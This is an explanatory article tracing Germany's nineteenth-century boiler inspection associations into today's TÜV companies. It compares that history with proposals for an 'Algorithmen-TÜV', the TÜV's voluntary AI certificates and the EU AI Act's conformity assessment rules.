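# Germany's boiler inspection associations and the TÜV as a model for independent AI certification

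## How boiler owners' associations became the TÜV

TÜV is short for Technischer Überwachungsverein, "technical inspection association". Several German and Austrian companies carry the name. They test and certify technical equipment, from cars and lifts to fairground rides and medical devices. Most Germans know the TÜV from the regular roadworthiness test of their car, and the word has come to mean any independent check. People who are unhappy with schools or red tape call for a "school TÜV" or a "bureaucracy TÜV". German politicians, researchers and the TÜV companies themselves call for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an independent inspector for algorithms and artificial intelligence.

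Advocates of independent AI certification often cite the TÜV's origins. In 1866 a group of boiler owners in Baden, then a separate grand duchy in south-west Germany, founded an association to inspect their own steam boilers, and owners elsewhere did the same. The usual account is that industry took responsibility for a dangerous new machine, explosions became rare, and the state stepped back. Much of that is true, but the state did more than the TÜV companies' anniversary pages suggest, and the evidence on explosions is thinner.

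### Why boilers exploded, and what an inspector did

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. The water also cools the metal. When the water level fell too low, the plates overheated and could crack. The sudden loss of pressure then made the remaining hot water flash into steam, which tore the vessel apart. Scale, the crust left by hard water, kept the plates from cooling properly. Corrosion thinned them, and some of the iron was poor.

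The way people ran boilers added to the danger. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980) describes steam users who laid bricks on the safety valve (the loaded valve that lets steam out above a set pressure) to get more power, and a 12-year-old boy in complete charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and those in the 1860s killed 710 people. Better recording and the spread of steam power explain some of that rise. Boilers also burst in German factories. According to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*, owners put boilers close to the machines to save steam, so explosions happened in the middle of the workforce.

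An engineer could inspect a boiler from outside while it ran, trying out the feed pumps, water gauge, safety valve and fire controls. For an internal inspection, the owner had to shut the boiler down so that the engineer could climb in and look at the plates. There was also a pressure test. Schlusser's *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossherzogthum Baden* (1889), a collection of building and fire regulations, reprints the German rules for it, which date from 29 May 1871. The tester closed every opening and put the boiler under water pressure, a fairly safe way to find a weak boiler because water hardly compresses. If the owner meant to run the boiler at 5 atmospheres (here, kilograms per square centimetre) or less, the test pressure was twice the working pressure. Above that, it was the working pressure plus 5 atmospheres. The boiler passed if its walls kept their shape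 and no water came through the seams except as mist or fine beads.

Every new boiler had to pass this test before bricklayers walled it in, as did any boiler after a major repair. The rules also required a safety valve, two separate devices for reading the water level, and a pressure gauge with a visible mark at the permitted maximum.

Inspection intervals varied from state to state. The *Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums, betreffend die Genehmigung und Untersuchung von Dampfkesseln*, an August 1894 decree in the Gesetzblatt für das Herzogthum Oldenburg, set out a full schedule for that small northern duchy. Stationary boilers needed an external inspection every two years, and an internal inspection and a pressure test every six. Boilers on wheels and on ships had shorter intervals. The inspector also had to check whether the stoker could work the safety devices and knew what to do in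 an emergency.

### From Manchester to Mannheim

The idea of an owners' association came from England. In 1851 the engineer William Fairbairn told an inquest into an explosion that an association, under the local authorities or the government, ought to keep registers of boilers. Within two years he had dropped the government from the plan. The association that became the Manchester Steam Users' Association opened in January 1855 with 271 members, out of the 635 steam users he had invited. According to Bartrip, a firm within 35 miles of Manchester paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The association employed inspectors, who visited regularly and wrote reports, with one copy for the files and one for the member. They could only advise, and the rules stressed that responsibility stayed with the member. Fairbairn said openly that he also wanted to remove "any pretence for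 Government inspection".

On 28 January 1865, a boiler exploded in the brewery "Zum Großen Mayerhof" in Mannheim, killing the attendant and badly injuring four other men. A crack had let the water level drop. An inspector might well have found the crack in time, but Baden had no boiler inspection. This account comes from Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a sponsored local history page. On 6 January 1866, with the support of the Baden government, 22 entrepreneurs (some accounts count 20) founded the Gesellschaft zur Ueberwachung und Versicherung von Dampfkesseln, the Society for the Supervision and Insurance of Steam Boilers.

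Hardly anyone joined at first, and the society could not afford an inspector for more than two years. It could hire one only after the Baden trade ministry issued a decree in 1868 calling on all boiler owners to join, so Mannheim was not a case of pure self-help. The society chose Carl Isambert, a 29-year-old mechanical engineer from an ironworks, who started on 13 October 1868 and set off on a first tour of the grand duchy within days. He found design faults, safety valves wedged shut, and owners and stokers who did not know how to run their boilers, so he also had to do a good deal of teaching. On the second tour he found much less to complain about, and a year later he told the members that none of the boilers inspected was in acute danger of exploding. He wrote that some owners waited for the inspector "like a sick person awaits a doctor".

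Hamburg's boiler operators and shipping companies founded the second German association on 15 June 1869, again after the English model. Munich followed in 1870. In October 1872 textile manufacturers founded an association in Elberfeld and Barmen, today's Wuppertal, which grew into TÜV Rheinland. Within ten years of the Mannheim founding, Germany had about twenty such associations. They were generally called Dampfkessel-Überwachungs-Vereine (boiler inspection associations), or DÜV.

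### Who paid, who inspected, and what the state handed over

Boiler owners paid for the inspection associations, which employed the engineers. A single owner could not choose the inspector or dismiss one who found too many defects, but the owners as a group could, because the association belonged to them.

Prussia had regulated boilers since 1831, and a law of 7 May 1856 required owners to admit royal district building officials at regular intervals and pay them a fee. *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* (Poerschke 1911) explains that these officials checked only from outside whether the safety devices worked, and nobody looked inside the boiler. Owners in several places formed associations early on to provide internal inspections, so private inspection in Prussia began as a supplement to state inspection.

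Insurers differed from inspection associations because they had to pay when a boiler burst. The Manchester association at first refused to offer insurance because it thought cover would make owners careless. Competitors offered it from 1859, and Bartrip shows how the two services became mixed. Owners took out token policies of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and insurers, with so little at stake, sometimes did not inspect. By 1864 Manchester had lost so much business that it began to guarantee the boilers it had inspected. Inspection and insurance were never fully separate in Mannheim either, since the founders had put insurance into their society's name and articles from the start. Unlike a boiler maker, which wants to sell the boiler and normally stops checking it after the sale, the association's engineer had nothing to sell and returned to inspect it again.

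The 1871 date that many popular accounts give for association members' exemption from state inspection is doubtful. The German rules of May 1871 cover construction, fittings, testing and installation, and in Schlusser's reprint they contain no exemption for members. For Baden, the texts suggest 1874. A law of 22 January 1874, also in Schlusser, required owners to keep their boilers safe, allow official experts to inspect them and pay for the inspection. An owner who kept a dangerous boiler running risked a fine of up to 600 marks or three months in prison. The order of 14 March 1874 that put this law into effect assigned the examination of a new boiler to the official expert or, if the owner already belonged to an association, to the association's expert. The association had to equip its engineers with an officially certified pressure gauge.

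Other states made their own rules, and Oldenburg's show how much control a government could keep. Under the decree in the Gesetzblatt für das Herzogthum Oldenburg, the state's trade inspectors checked boilers by default. The ministry could exempt an association's members from these regular visits and withdraw the exemption at any time. In return, the association had to send the ministry a yearly list of its members and their boilers, an overview of all tests with their results, and an annual report. It also had to tell the trade inspectors at once whenever a boiler came under its supervision or left it. In exceptional cases the ministry could give the same privilege to a single company, such as a private railway or a shipping line, that had suitable arrangements for inspecting its own boilers. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* credits the Mannheim society's success with "the abandonment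 of state inspections", but "delegation" seems more accurate, since the law required inspection and the owner could choose who carried it out.

Unlike their German counterparts, British inspectors had no power to enforce their findings. In 1870 the chairman of one boiler insurer told a parliamentary committee that the company could only refuse to renew a policy, and that owners had kept running boilers it had turned down, sometimes with disastrous results. Fewer than 20,000 British boilers were under independent inspection that year, out of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000. In Baden, by contrast, 4,276 boilers were under supervision at the end of 1904, according to the official count in *Die Dampfkesselüberwachung nach dem Stande vom Jahresschluß 1904*. The Mannheim society supervised 4,078 of them, or 95 percent, and the interior ministry and the state railway supervised the other 198, which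 belonged to four owners. That year the grand duchy's inspectors carried out 8,448 external inspections, 1,811 internal inspections and 1,122 pressure tests. They found defects serious enough to ask the authorities to intervene only eleven times, but owners in Baden knew that inspectors could make such a request.

### How much safer boilers became

The TÜV companies cite figures that look impressive at first sight. According to the anniversary history that TÜV Rheinland published in 2022, Germany had 60,000 boilers and 18 explosions in 1879, and 140,000 boilers and 14 explosions twenty years later. The rate fell by two thirds, from 3 explosions per 10,000 boilers to 1. Single years with such small counts can mislead, but 1879 does not seem to have been unusual. TÜV Nord gives a total of more than 200 explosions for the years 1877 to 1890, or around 15 a year, and nearly 200 deaths.

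Boilers did get safer, but it is harder to tell whether the associations were the cause. The official German series starts only in 1877, eleven years after Mannheim, so it has no baseline from before the associations existed. Much else also changed in those decades. Mild steel, which is stronger, replaced wrought iron from about 1865, and in the 1870s builders began using drilled holes and machine riveting. Baden made inspection a legal duty. In 1881 the associations agreed on common principles for testing boiler materials, the "Würzburg standards", and in 1884 they added the "Hamburg standards" for calculating how thick the plates of a new boiler must be. Before these standards, each expert decided alone what counted as sound. Because the associations created the standards, they should get some of the credit for better boiler construction.

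Britain is the obvious comparison because it did not make inspection of factory boilers compulsory in these years. Deaths there still fell, from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year in 1881–1885, while the use of boilers grew fast. Bartrip finds the decline hard to explain and lists better materials and construction, private inspection, medical care, more competent workers and managers, and a new law on employers' liability as possible causes. Britain had 46 explosions in 1879. Dividing that by witnesses' 1870 estimates of the number of boilers gives a rate of roughly 2.3 to 4.6 per 10,000, though the true rate was probably lower, as there must have been more boilers by 1879. The German rate of 3 is within that range. The two countries may have counted explosions differently, so this is only weak evidence that the German system had not made a dramatic difference by then.

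TÜV Nord claims that the Manchester association had a tenth as many accidents as the state inspectors in Prussia. Even if the number is right, the comparison is poor. A witness before the British committee pointed out that the firms that paid for inspection were the ones with careful managers, who kept their boilers in good order anyway.

Better evidence comes from inspectors who visited the same district more than once. In the Magdeburg association's district, the engineer Rudolf Weinlig recorded external damage on 60 percent of boilers in 1871 and on 20 percent in 1873. Internal defects, which hardly anyone had looked for before, fell from 30 to 16 percent. Isambert's second tour of Baden also suggests improvement. Steel and riveting cannot have changed that much in two years, so most of the improvement probably came from inspectors telling owners what to fix. However, these are the associations'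 own figures, and they cover defects rather than explosions.

The associations also trained stokers, most of whom were unskilled and badly paid, to make boilers safer. The Magdeburg association hired a stoker as a travelling teacher in 1874, but factory owners saw little point in paying for lessons. They changed their minds in 1885, when a competition showed that trained stokers used half as much coal as untrained ones to produce the same amount of steam.

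### Lifts, cars and stock companies

The associations' powers grew with their reputation. In 1884 Weinlig persuaded Bismarck, then Prussian prime minister, that the associations should also license boilers and approve them after installation. From 1 April 1900 they could also inspect non-members' boilers. By then 28 associations with 273 engineers supervised 89,000 boilers, a little under two thirds of the total if TÜV Rheinland's figure of 140,000 is right. According to Meile der Innovationen, the arrangement saved the states money and let companies keep officials out of their works.

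Around 1900 the boiler engineers also began to test electrical installations, lifts and mountain railways. In September 1906 Baden required anyone who wanted to put a car on the road to submit a report by an officially recognised expert. It gave the task to the Mannheim boiler society, which sent twelve of its engineers to the car maker Benz & Cie. to learn about motor vehicles. Regular car inspections became compulsory in 1938, but many owners ignored them until 1961, when a dated sticker on the number plate made overdue cars easy to spot.

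The name changed from DÜV to TÜV under the Nazi regime, which placed the associations under central state control. TÜV Rheinland dates the name change to 1936, while the Mannheim account dates it to 1938. The associations may have adopted the new name at different times. After the war, they became self-governing again.

Today's TÜV companies are mostly stock companies owned at least partly by associations. TÜV Rheinland set up its stock company in 1993, and the association still owns all the shares. At TÜV Süd, the successor of the Mannheim society, an association holds 74.9 percent and a foundation the rest. Three associations share ownership of TÜV Nord. An agreement requires such an association to own at least 25.1 percent of any company with "TÜV" in its name. The companies now compete with each other and with outsiders in most fields, including boiler and lift inspection since an ordinance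 of 2002. Factory owners, who in 1880 paid dues to an association that covered their region, are now customers who can take their contracts elsewhere. TÜV Rheinland now earns almost half its revenue abroad.

DEKRA, a large competitor often mentioned alongside the TÜV, began in Berlin in 1925 as an association for inspecting motor vehicles, not boilers.

### The terms of European product testing

Boilers in the European Union now fall under the same system of rules as most other technical products, and people debating AI have adopted terms from that system.

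*Conformity assessment* means showing that a product, a process or an organisation meets specified requirements. The maker may do this alone, which the AI Act calls internal control, or an outside body may do it. Under the EU's rules for pressure equipment, the choice depends on the hazard. The maker checks its own work in the lowest regulated category, and an outside body must take part in the higher ones.

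That outside body needs to be competent and impartial, and *accreditation* is the official confirmation that it is. In Germany a single organisation, DAkkS, grants it. A *notified body* is a testing or certification organisation that an EU state has designated for assessments under a particular EU law and has reported, or "notified", to the European Commission. The designation holds only for that law, so a notified body for lifts cannot act as one for medical devices unless the state designates it for those too. The TÜV companies are notified bodies in many fields. They are private firms and the manufacturer pays them, but the state decides whether to designate them and can withdraw the designation.

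EU product laws tend to state general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. A *harmonised standard* is one that a European standards organisation has written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Manufacturers can choose not to follow it, but they must then prove compliance another way. The Würzburg and Hamburg standards worked similarly. Engineers in private associations wrote them, and the state came to treat them as official rules.

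The *CE marking* is the pair of letters on products such as toys, chargers and boilers. By applying it, the manufacturer declares that the product meets all applicable EU requirements. No outside body has examined a large share of the products that carry the marking, though many buyers take it for a test seal. If a notified body took part in the production stage, its four-digit number appears next to the letters.

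## What an "Algorithmen-TÜV" would be

People use "Algorithmen-TÜV" and "KI-TÜV" (KI is the German abbreviation for AI) to describe very different institutions, although both names suggest a software version of the compulsory car test. The inspector might be a state agency, a private certifier or a university researcher. Some proposals would let inspectors examine the program code, while others cover only the input data and the resulting decisions, or the provider's own procedures. Inspection might take place before the system goes on sale, at intervals, or only after complaints, and it might be voluntary.

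It is unclear who coined the word "Algorithmen-TÜV". The detailed German proposals date from 2019 to 2022, before the EU adopted its AI Act, and the TÜV plays a surprisingly small part in them.

### Proposals from 2019 to 2022

The most detailed plan came from the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), which had published its first theses on the subject in 2017. Its *Algorithmenkontrolle* (2019) called for a state-backed control system involving several institutions. Lawmakers would first decide which systems matter, for example because they affect fundamental rights or because people depend on them to get into a market. Computer opponents in video games and ordinary spam filters would need no inspection. A voice assistant would need no approval, but an authority could test it at any time. Systems in especially sensitive fields, such as health care and automated driving, would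 need approval before they went on the market.

Inspectors could examine riskier systems in more depth. In the lower risk classes, they would feed test data through an interface and check, for example, whether the system disadvantages one group. In a higher class, the operator would have to give them access to the training data, and they could recalculate the error rates the operator had reported. In a still higher class, they could audit the code.

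In this plan, the TÜV is an example of a private body to which lawmakers could delegate inspections. Under German law, such a body is a *Beliehener*, a private party that exercises public powers. The boiler inspection associations were in a similar position, but vzbv does not argue from their history. It uses newer models, including data protection law, the rules on hazardous substances and the supervision of high-frequency trading.

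Many of the federation's ideas come from a legal report it commissioned, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (Martini, 2019). The report gives the example of a website that treats slow mouse movements as a sign of an unhappy customer, when the visitor may be tired or have a slow computer. Martini, a professor of administrative law, thinks a general right to contest such conclusions would go too far, because the law gives nobody control over what others think of them. He considers it more important to check whether the model's assumptions hold, and thinks a supervisory authority is best placed to do so. The authority can also examine trade secrets without making them public. Martini, too, draws on existing regulation, such as the duty to label algorithmic trades.

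In *Qualitätskontrolle für Predictive Analysis* (2019), the economist Wagner and the lawyer Gerberding propose a kind of product safety law for predictions, with minimum standards for the results. They start from the problem that a sound method can still predict badly. EU data protection law only recommends "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", and a company could follow every rule of statistics and still produce scores barely better than guesses. They take their measures from medical testing. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people a test wrongly flags as infected, and the false negative rate is the share of infected people it misses.

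Wagner and Gerberding would not set such standards everywhere. Nobody needs legal protection from a bad music recommendation, and a company that is mainly hurting itself with poor predictions will improve or abandon them anyway. In lending and hiring, however, the damage falls on the people being scored. Wagner and Gerberding reject a general "Algorithm Act", name no inspecting body and mention neither the TÜV nor boilers.

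In *Ein KI-TÜV für Europa*, the lawyer Ferdinand Müller describes a way of sorting systems by risk that he developed with Martin Schüßler and Elsa Kirchner. The article borrows the TÜV's name for its title but describes no inspecting body and no boiler history. The federal government's Data Ethics Commission had ranked systems on a single scale, according to the severity and likelihood of harm. The three researchers prefer a grid. One axis is for risks in the system itself, such as biased data or results that nobody can explain, and the other is for risks that come from its use. An opaque dating app falls in the green area because people choose to use it and have little to lose. COMPAS, which uses 137 parameters to predict whether defendants in the United States will reoffend, falls in the red. Using fewer parameters could make it less biased and easier to understand, and so move it to yellow.

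Müller, Schüßler and Kirchner (2020), in *Die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, list measures that could follow from a system's place on the grid, including a supervisory authority, special certificates and compulsory insurance. They also warn that a system that keeps learning may become less correct after passing a one-off test.

In *Wie man Künstliche Intelligenz regulieren sollte*, Wagner (2022) proposes that researchers do the testing. They would have a legal right to the input data and decisions of critical AI systems, while the code could stay secret. German road traffic law already provides for something similar, with the Federal Motor Transport Authority supplying researchers with anonymised driving data from self-driving cars. Wagner mentions the TÜV only to say that building up its testing capacity would not be enough, and that public research institutes would also need permanent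 funding for the same work. Parts of this agenda were already in the 2021 federal coalition agreement, which promised better access to research data and a prompt review of how to make credit scoring more transparent.

| Proposal | Who inspects | What they inspect | When | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vzbv | Existing authorities, or private bodies acting for them | Outputs; in higher risk classes also data and code | Before sale in sensitive fields, and at any time in use | Yes, above a risk threshold |
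| Martini | Supervisory authorities with a technical support unit | The model's assumptions and its results | Before use in sensitive fields, and during operation | Yes, in sensitive fields |
| Wagner and Gerberding | Left open | Accuracy and fairness of results | Left open | Yes, where errors mainly hurt the people scored |
| Müller and colleagues | A supervisory authority, as one option | Risks of the system and of its use | Before introduction, with automatic alarms in use as an option | Depends on the place on the grid |
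| Wagner | Researchers, and regulators where needed | Inputs and outputs, not code | No fixed date | Yes, as a duty to give access to data |

### A credit score under two of the proposals

Suppose a bank uses a system to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and refuses a loan to anyone above a certain risk. An employee signs the decision but can rarely change it. Credit scoring was controversial in Germany when these proposals appeared. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had ruled that credit bureaus did not have to explain to people how they calculated a score.

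The consumer federation vzbv's plan would start by classifying the system by risk. A refused loan can threaten someone's livelihood, so vzbv names lending as a field where lawmakers could require a check or approval in advance. The operator would publish a risk assessment in a public register, with the kinds of data behind the model and its error rates for different groups. The responsible authority, or a body such as the TÜV acting for it, would test the system by submitting made-up applications through the interface. The inspector could then examine the training data and, if the risk class allowed, the code.

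Once the system was running, the bank would have to keep checking that it complied with the law. The authority could inspect the system at any time, order the bank to change the data or the criteria, and as a last resort prohibit the system. A customer who did not get a loan could demand to know which data had counted against them and how heavily.

Wagner would start with the system's decisions rather than its code. The bank would have to let researchers see the system's inputs and outputs and run their own test cases. Without reading any code, they could then apply the kind of standard that Wagner and Gerberding had proposed. In an invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for loans, and 950 in each group would repay. If the system turns down 95 of the reliable women and 38 of the reliable men, it wrongly refuses 10 percent of the women who would repay and 4 percent of the men who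 would.

In practice the calculation is harder, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot show that she would have repaid it. Researchers would have to estimate the false refusals from people who did get loans, perhaps from another bank. The figures would also show the gap but not its cause. An inspector with access to the training data has a better chance of finding out whether, for example, old lending decisions had led the system to score women lower. The federation's approach could also stop a bad system before it turned anyone away, whereas patterns in real decisions appear only after people have lost out. But it needs authorities with considerable technical skill, which vzbv itself says they cannot be assumed to have, so it wants a central unit to support them. Wagner's approach needs less access and could draw on many research groups, though somebody would still have to act on their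 findings.

### What the TÜV companies have built

The TÜV companies have meanwhile developed their own voluntary AI certification. Since 2023 they have run a joint venture for AI testing, the TÜV AI.Lab. Their umbrella association, the TÜV-Verband, announced a common certificate on 7 September 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*. The heads of the companies launched the programme at a conference in Berlin on 26 November, and regular operation is to begin in 2027. The TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* names three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege. The TÜV companies want to use the lessons from the pilots to settle the final test criteria.

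The programme offers three certificates, and a company can choose any of them independently of the others (Hesse 2026, *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*). The right one depends on where the system is used and what could go wrong there.

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class.
- **AI Risk Coverage** looks at the risks of a particular use. Inspectors go through documents and visit the provider to see how it limits those risks.
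- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs.

Going by this description, an AI Risk Coverage certificate for the bank's credit score would mean that inspectors had examined how the provider handles the risks. It would not necessarily mean that anyone had measured how often the score is wrong, which is the figure Wagner and Gerberding care about. Even AI Assurance covers only the properties the testers selected. Hesse points out that no certificate can guarantee error-free AI. A voluntary certificate also does not replace the assessments the AI Act requires.

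Labels could also become too numerous. TÜV SÜD has its own test mark for low-risk AI, first used in energy-saving automatic sliding doors and in driverless vehicles that move goods around warehouses and factories. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, the TÜV AI.Lab is also helping to develop a voluntary quality standard for low-risk systems within the MISSION KI initiative. The AI Core Check is a third offer for systems outside the high-risk class. In 2019, vzbv warned that certificates stop being a useful guide for consumers when there are too many on the market, especially if the standards behind them are hard to see.

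### Demands for the most capable models

The TÜV companies do not think a voluntary certificate is enough for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. On 21 September 2026 the TÜV-Verband called for compulsory tests before such a model may go on the market. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, referred to recent security incidents. Public authorities could do the testing or commission independent organisations to do it. A public commission would differ from the certificates, where the provider is the customer, and the developer presumably could not pick its own tester. The association also asked for more resources for the EU's AI Office in Brussels and the AI Safety and Security Institute in Berlin, and for international agreements that lead to binding safety rules.

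The TÜV-Verband and the TÜV AI.Lab have since set out their position in a joint white paper, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*. It calls for independent tests, a build-up of testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework. The call for expertise is sensible, because checking how a care-advice program handles odd questions is very different from finding out whether a frontier model could break into a computer network, and experience with the first will be of limited help with the second.

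The TÜV companies cite a survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over by the polling company forsa to show that the public wants independent testing. Hesse reports that 73 percent consider voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. When asked whom they trust most to test the safety of AI, 55 percent chose independent testing organisations and only 6 percent chose the makers. The TÜV commissioned the survey and sells such testing, so the 73 percent figure calls for some caution, particularly as people can call a seal important without paying for it. The gap between testers and makers is harder to dismiss because it is so wide. Still, the survey measures trust, which the TÜV has earned largely with cars and machines, and is little evidence of how well anyone can test AI.

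Academics have already used earlier surveys of this kind. In 2020, Müller and colleagues cited a survey by the TÜV association as evidence that most Germans wanted a special testing body for AI along with state regulation.

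## What the EU AI Act asks of outside assessors

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, settles much of what the German proposals left open. It requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. For most of the sensitive uses it lists, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) carries out that assessment alone. These uses include lending and hiring, where several of the German proposals called for outside checks. An outside assessor is required mainly when AI is a safety part in a product that already needed outside assessment, and for some biometric systems.

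An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts, toys, medical devices and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment of that product.

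*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

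### Article 43 step by step

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. The provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise, including when no standards exist, the provider must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

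For all other Annex III uses, the only procedure is internal control, described in Annex VI. First, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies with the rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Finally, it confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider assesses itself even where standards are lacking. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, but it had not done so by July 2026.

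AI in a product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's own law if Section A of Annex I lists the law. The assessment then covers the AI Act's requirements and, since the July amendment, includes an audit of the provider's quality management system. Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery. Little of the Act applies directly to these products, and their own laws are supposed to incorporate its requirements.

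A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

| Type of system | Procedure | Notified body before sale? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric, standards fully applied | Internal control or Annex VII | Provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
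| Biometric, standards missing or not fully applied | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | Internal control | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Section A products, such as lifts and boilers | Product law, plus a QMS audit | Usually | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in Section B products, such as cars and machinery | Product law | Depends on that law | Varies; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

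### What a notified body does under Annex VII

Annex VII combines an audit of the company with an examination of the AI system. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and submits a description of its quality management system, which must cover design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. The notified body checks whether these procedures satisfy the Act.

The notified body then examines the technical documentation of the particular system. The provider must give it full access to the training, validation and test data where the assessment requires it. The notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can request access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after trying all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for the request. If the system fails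 the assessment because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

A certificate is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products. The notified body can renew it after a new assessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body audits the provider regularly, may enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may retest the certified system. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance.

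On paper this is a thorough inspection, comparable to that for the higher risk classes in vzbv's plan. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and gives no figures. Until there are standards, each notified body will have to decide for itself how many errors are too many, as boiler experts did before the Würzburg and Hamburg standards.

### A CV-screening tool and a face-recognition system

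Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts some systems that only perform narrow procedural tasks, which might include a program that puts CVs into a uniform format, but the ranking tool does not qualify because it profiles people.

The company assesses the hiring tool itself, under a procedure called internal control, then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and enters the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool before the first employer uses it. If applicants complain later, the market surveillance authority can demand the documentation and the data sets and, if these are not enough, the source code. The bank's credit score from the earlier example goes through the same procedure. The law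 therefore does not require the advance check by an authority or a TÜV that vzbv had considered for lending.

Suppose another company sells a system that compares the faces of people entering an arena with a list of banned visitors. (Whether data protection law permits this is a separate matter.) The system is a remote biometric identification system, unlike the face check that unlocks a phone, which only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

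If the company first sells the system in January 2028 and there are still no harmonised standards, it must have a notified body assess the system under Annex VII. It cannot lawfully put the system on the market if no notified body is available. But if it sells the first unit before 2 December 2027, it needs no assessment and can keep selling the same model until it significantly changes the design, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

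Once suitable standards for biometric systems exist and a company applies them in full, it can switch to internal control, which means assessing its own system. Compulsory outside assessment of these systems could therefore be temporary. Boiler owners, by contrast, still had to let inspectors in after standards existed.

### An AI safety control on a steam boiler

A factory orders a boiler with a machine-learning controller that shuts off the burner when it recognises from sensor readings that the water is about to fall too low. The Pressure Equipment Directive calls a device that shuts equipment down before it exceeds its limits a "safety accessory" and places such devices in category IV, the highest hazard category. A device made for specific equipment may instead share that equipment's category, but a factory boiler holding 5,000 litres at 10 bar is also in category IV.

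Category IV equipment always requires assessment by a notified body, and the July amendment left the Directive in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act. The controller is therefore high-risk under the Act, because it is a safety component in a product that needs outside assessment.

For a single boiler, the maker would probably choose unit verification. A notified body examines the design and then checks the finished boiler, including a pressure test, normally at no less than 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure. From August 2028, it must also examine the controller's technical documentation and, if the maker's tests are inadequate, test the controller itself. The original AI Act would have allowed the assessment to end there, but the amended Article 43 also requires the notified body to audit the maker's quality management system and return for periodic audits.

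The Directive also requires safety accessories to be independent of other functions, unless those functions cannot affect safety, and to follow design principles such as fail-safe behaviour, redundancy and self-diagnosis. It is hard to prove that a learned model fails safely, so a cautious maker would probably install a conventional low-water cut-off next to it.

A boiler program that only adjusts the burner to save fuel is not a safety component, because the amended Act excludes pure performance optimisation. The same program is a safety component if an error it makes could overheat the boiler. If the maker builds the safety controller for a particular boiler in the lowest category, which requires no outside assessment, the controller can fall outside the high-risk class even though its job is to prevent an explosion.

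### Gaps between the AI Act and product law

The small boiler is an example of a wider problem. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) records which procedures each product law in Section A allows for which products. All four researchers work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own name.

They found that AI in a product that needs no outside assessment is not classed as high-risk, whatever risks the AI adds. The provider then needs no assessment by a notified body and does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Their most serious example is custom-made medical devices. Diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient can belong to the highest risk class for medical devices. But if it is custom-made and not an implant, it needs no outside assessment under medical device law, so the AI in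 it is not high-risk under the AI Act.

Linking the two classifications spares manufacturers a double assessment, and Jacobs and colleagues accept that it makes sense where a malfunction cannot injure anyone. But lawmakers wrote most of the product laws without AI in mind. The mapping shows which products the law lets through, but not how many dangerous systems take this route. The July amendment did not close the gap, and even added an exemption for products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

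The mapping is wrong on one point that concerns boilers. It treats Module A2, a procedure that makers can use for pressure equipment in category II, as requiring no outside body. The Pressure Equipment Directive's version requires an outside body, called a notified body, to make unannounced visits to check the manufacturer's final inspections. AI safety components in this category should therefore count as high-risk.

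Some product laws also allow procedures without an audit of the maker's organisation. In a type examination, for instance, a notified body examines a specimen, and the maker may then be allowed to ensure on its own that later units match it. Jacobs and colleagues consider this unsuitable for AI whose behaviour changes or is hard to predict, because much depends on how the maker responds to problems.

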